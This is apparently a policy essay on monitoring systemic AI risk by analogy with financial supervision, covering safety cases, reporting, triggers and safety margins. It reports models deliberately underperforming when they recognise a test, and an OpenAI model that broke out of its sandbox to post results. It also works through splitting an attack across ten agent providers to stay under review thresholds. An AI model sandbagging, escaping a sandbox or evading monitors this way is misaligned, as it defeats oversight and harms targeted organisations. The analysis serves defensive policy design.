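AI also changes faster than supervisors usually work. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took about 17 months, and hedge funds' borrowing had changed direction before the Bank published the results. In 17 months a leading developer may replace its best model several times. For this reason, Mehta would measure risk over weeks to a few quarters, but that leaves little time to check whether a figure means anything before using it.

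The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI monitor has no comparable backstop if it misses something. When prevention failed in 2020 and 2022, central banks could create money and buy bonds. Mehta points out that no equivalent exists for an AI system that has started to cause damage across many organisations. Backups can restore lost files but not the privacy of stolen medical records.

### What may make it easier

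Only a few companies develop the leading models. The Bank of England needed about 50 firms to cover 60 per cent of gilt trading, whereas six companies signed the White House accord in September. A monitor could learn a great deal from such a small group, but it would also need to hear from some of the thousands of companies that build on their models.

Agents also leave detailed records that a computer can search. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of past runs. Financial supervisors could not have searched the phone calls between pension funds and their managers this way.

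Daníelsson's main worry about financial models is that nobody knows how investors will react until a crisis comes, but a tester can also put a copy of an AI agent through the same simulated crisis a thousand times and count how often it does something harmful. The results are less reliable than they seem because, according to research that Mehta cites, some models recognise a test and deliberately do worse in it. A simulation of agents also leaves out how people will react to a crisis.

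The biggest advantage may be that a developer can withdraw a hosted model everywhere at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026. After Amazon researchers got round a safeguard on its new model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the order at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. According to the Free Press Journal, the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. TechCentral reports that the shutdown took effect overnight and that access returned two weeks later.

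No supervisor could have closed Archegos's positions overnight without causing the losses it wanted to prevent. Withdrawing an AI model can also do harm. Daníelsson warns that organisations may come to depend on AI so heavily that turning it off causes more disruption than leaving it on. The two models Anthropic withdrew in June were only days old, so few customers can have relied on them for anything critical, and its other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that had run hospital systems for two years could do more harm.

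### A harmful pattern in ten harmless parts

Suppose an attacker wants to use AI agents to find a way into a hospital's payroll system. Ten companies rent out agents, and each reviews any customer whose agent sends more than 100 unusual requests a day to one outside system. The attacker opens an account with every company and has each agent send 60 a day, so no company reviews the attacker's account, even though the payroll system receives 600 unusual requests a day.

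| | As each company sees it | Across all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts involved | 1 | 10 |
| Unusual requests to the hospital | 60 | 600 |
| Number that leads to a review | More than 100 | Nobody has set one |
| Outcome | No review | No review |

Each of Archegos's banks also saw a modest share of its positions, but the banks could have added up their exposures in dollars. Before these ten companies could combine their records, they would have to agree on what makes a request unusual and record the hospital under the same name.

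A developer may see more than any one of the ten companies can. If six of them use the same developer's hosted model, that developer has records of 360 of the requests. If the other four run published models on their own computers, no developer has a record of the remaining 240. The hospital receives all 600, but it may assume they come from ten unconnected visitors.

Pooling the counts would reveal the attack but also produce many false alarms. Suppose the companies' agents visit 10,000 outside systems a day, and 1 per cent of these receive more than 100 unusual requests in total for innocent reasons, perhaps because thousands of customers are filing their taxes. The monitor would get about 100 false alerts a day, along with the one about the hospital. It would need a second clue, such as ten accounts opened in the same hour, to decide which alerts to check first.

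The same problem can occur within a single agent's work. Kahn reports that OpenAI found its models were getting better at combining innocent-looking steps into something harmful, and that OpenAI concluded it should monitor whole tasks as well as each step. OpenAI could do this because it had the whole record, whereas a monitor in the hospital's case would have to assemble one.

### How much a safety case can rest on a monitor

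A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The operator states what could go wrong and explains, with evidence, why each danger is unlikely or survivable. A regulator can then challenge any step.

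In a safety case for an AI agent that pays invoices, the developer might argue that the agent can reach only the accounts system, that a person approves every large payment, and that thousands of tests found no serious errors. The developer can support all of this with evidence about its own product. It might also claim that an outside monitor will catch any harm that arises when this agent interacts with other companies' agents. That claim depends on what other companies report and how quickly somebody responds, and the developer doesn't control either of these or know much about them.

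The claim is also easy to overstate, because a monitor has to catch what the earlier safeguards missed. Suppose a developer's controls stop 950 of 1,000 harmful attempts, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of harmful attempts in general. The 50 that passed the controls are likely to be the ones that look most innocent. If the monitor catches only 20 per cent of those, 40 will get through, rather than the 10 that the developer might claim in its safety case.

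One way to test an AI monitor is to plant harmful patterns and count how many it catches. A monitor that catches only 90 per cent of them has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so a run of 29 would be fair evidence that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent. Similar evidence for a 99 per cent catch rate would require a run of 299. The result would apply only to patterns like the planted ones.

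Mehta proposes exercises that would supply some of this evidence, but his paper contains no experiments. Until someone runs such tests, a safety case should give almost no weight to the claim that a monitor will catch combined risks, and should be convincing without it. A developer could more reasonably claim that good records will let investigators work out afterwards what happened, since OpenAI has already done that.

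### The timing condition

Even a monitor that notices everything is useful only if somebody can respond in time. To prevent a harm,

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The times on both sides start when the danger begins, and the three steps on the left happen one after another. The dates of the gilt crisis and of Silicon Valley Bank's failure show that one response to an event can meet the condition while another response to the same event does not.

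| Response | Time to harm | Time the response took | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England buys gilts, 2022 | About five days | Just under five days | Yes, by hours |
| Pension schemes send cash to their pooled funds, 2022 | Three working days | Typically one or two weeks | No |
| Supervisors make SVB fix its liquidity, from the findings of November 2021 | 16 months | Unfinished after 16 months | No |
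| Authorities guarantee deposits, from SVB's announcement in March 2023 | Two days for SVB, longer for most banks | Four days | Only for other banks |

In the gilt crisis, noticing the problem took the longest, because the scale of the coming sales became clear only three days after the tax announcement. The Bank of England then had about a day and a half to decide what to do, and it could start buying gilts within hours of deciding. At SVB, supervisors had noticed the problem long before the run and spent most of their time deciding how to respond.

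AI agents can cause harm very quickly. Kahn describes an OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions, including one to post its results on a public website that its sandbox blocked. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results. An outside monitor could not have received a report, judged it and issued an order within that hour. Only an automatic stop inside OpenAI could have met the condition. In June the FSB similarly warned that agents' mistakes in finance can "materialise at great speed", before staff notice or can intervene (Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026)).

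A systemic monitor might still protect other companies after the first breach. Suppose eleven companies use the same sandbox software, and an agent breaks out at the first one today. Agents at the other ten would find the same weakness one at a time, every two days from day 2 to day 20. If the first company takes 9 days to notice and report the breach, the monitor takes 2 days to decide what to do and the others take 5 days to repair their software, the repair is in place on day 16, in time to protect the last two companies. If the first company took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the intrusion into Australia's Medicare website, the repair would come too late for all ten.

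### Four remedies and what they cost

The sandbox example gives a rough way to compare remedies. The last row covers the case where half of the ten companies have a working second barrier around their sandbox.

| Remedy | What changes | Repair in place | Companies spared, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Day 16 | 2 |
| Wider reporting duties | Noticing and reporting take 3 days instead of 9 | Day 10 | 5 |
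| Joint exercises | Repairs take 3 days instead of 5 | Day 14 | 3 |
| Preset triggers | Deciding takes no time | Day 14 | 3 |
| All three together | All of the above | Day 6 | 7 |
| Safety margins alone | Half the companies have a second barrier | Never | 5 |

The figures are invented, so the ranking means little, but they show that safety margins, unlike the first three remedies, don't depend on somebody noticing the danger.

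Wider reporting duties would cover more kinds of incident and would extend to companies that build on AI models and companies that AI agents attack. American states have begun by requiring reports from developers. Bills in Congress for national reporting, independent audits and emergency shutdowns had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so a reporting duty works only if companies must also search their records for incidents.

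Monitoring has drawbacks beyond paperwork. Small companies may struggle with rules that large ones can easily meet. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Mehta adds that a government could use the reports to watch or punish companies it disliked, and suggests legal limits on their use and an expiry date for the scheme unless legislators renew it. A monitor that collected only counts and targets, as in the hospital example, would hold less information that could be stolen or misused.

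Joint exercises show whether companies' plans can all work at once. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20 asked technology suppliers, as well as financial firms, to prepare for disruptions at several firms at once. Suppose ten hospitals use one AI supplier and each plans to switch to the same second supplier if the first one fails. Each plan looks sensible, but the second supplier may have room for only three of the hospitals. No hospital could discover this alone, but a joint exercise would reveal it in a day.

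Exercises take up busy people's time, and they can give false comfort if the scenario is too mild. They also go out of date, so an AI exercise would need to take weeks rather than 17 months, which means testing fewer companies and dangers each time.

Preset triggers let authorities decide how to respond before they are under pressure. Daníelsson proposes that central banks announce a fall in prices at which they will step in automatically, because AI could shorten a crisis from days to minutes or hours. He thinks the promise would also discourage trading strategies that profit only from a deeper crash. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities might even use AI to manage their lending at intervals too short for people to react. A trigger for AI risk might suspend an agent that contacts a system outside its permitted list.

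A trigger will sometimes give a false alarm, which could be expensive if it shuts down a widely used model. People also change their behaviour around a known threshold, as investors in money market funds seem to have done in March 2020. An AI company might hurry to finish a model before stricter controls applied, or hide a test result. Mehta proposes adjusting most safeguards gradually and keeping sudden triggers for dangerous test results. But a trigger that managers can override may offer little protection, as Credit Suisse's limits on Archegos showed.

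Safety margins limit the damage even when nobody predicted it. A company can give an agent access to only the systems it needs, cap how much money the agent can move without approval, keep a second supplier and ensure staff can do critical work by hand. The FSB's June proposals included human approval for large transactions. Some margins can fail together, as with the hospitals that share a second supplier, or two suppliers that turn out to use the same underlying model.

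Safety margins take time and money every day. An agent that has to wait for approval is slower, a second supplier has to be paid, and staff have to keep doing some tasks by hand so they don't forget how. Companies racing to automate will be tempted to cut these margins, which is an argument for making some of them compulsory where failure could hurt people outside the company, such as in hospitals and payment systems.

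How quickly harm would occur seems the best guide to choosing between these remedies. When harm takes only minutes or hours, only safety margins and automatic triggers can work. When a weakness spreads between companies over days or weeks, reporting and practised repairs could prevent much of the damage. If a regulator could require only one of the four remedies, safety margins would be the safest choice, because they still help when the monitor has failed.

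### Whether finance is the wrong model

Mehta raises the strongest objections to his own approach. Auditors can check a bank's accounts because the accounts have to balance, but no similar constraint applies to a figure for a model's capability. Investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, and no market does that for the danger an AI system poses. A critic might therefore say that Mehta has borrowed the ratios and categories of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and that his approach would give false assurance.

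Another difficulty, which Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) mention in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, is that AI governance has no single overriding aim, whereas climate policy aims to cut emissions. Financial stability bodies also have a fairly clear main aim. A body responsible for cyber attacks, biological weapons, unreliable hospital software and lost jobs might produce the same long lists that critics fault the US Council for.

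Mehta replies that he is copying what financial tools do, not their exact form, and that trials would test his measures before anyone relied on them. This is convincing for reporting and joint exercises, because neither needs a single unit of risk and both would work much as they do in finance. It is less convincing for effective compute at risk. Banks have learned to game their own risk estimates, so the latest international rules don't let a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one. Mehta wants a similar floor for AI, but nobody yet knows what the standard figure for an AI model should be, whereas regulators know roughly what it should be for a bank from long experience.

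He also writes that the post-2008 reforms "solved" the problems he has in mind. The reforms made banks stronger, but the failures of 2020 to 2023 came after them, and several involved the correlated behaviour that his system is meant to detect. Designers of an AI monitor can learn more from how the financial monitors failed than from how they were organised.
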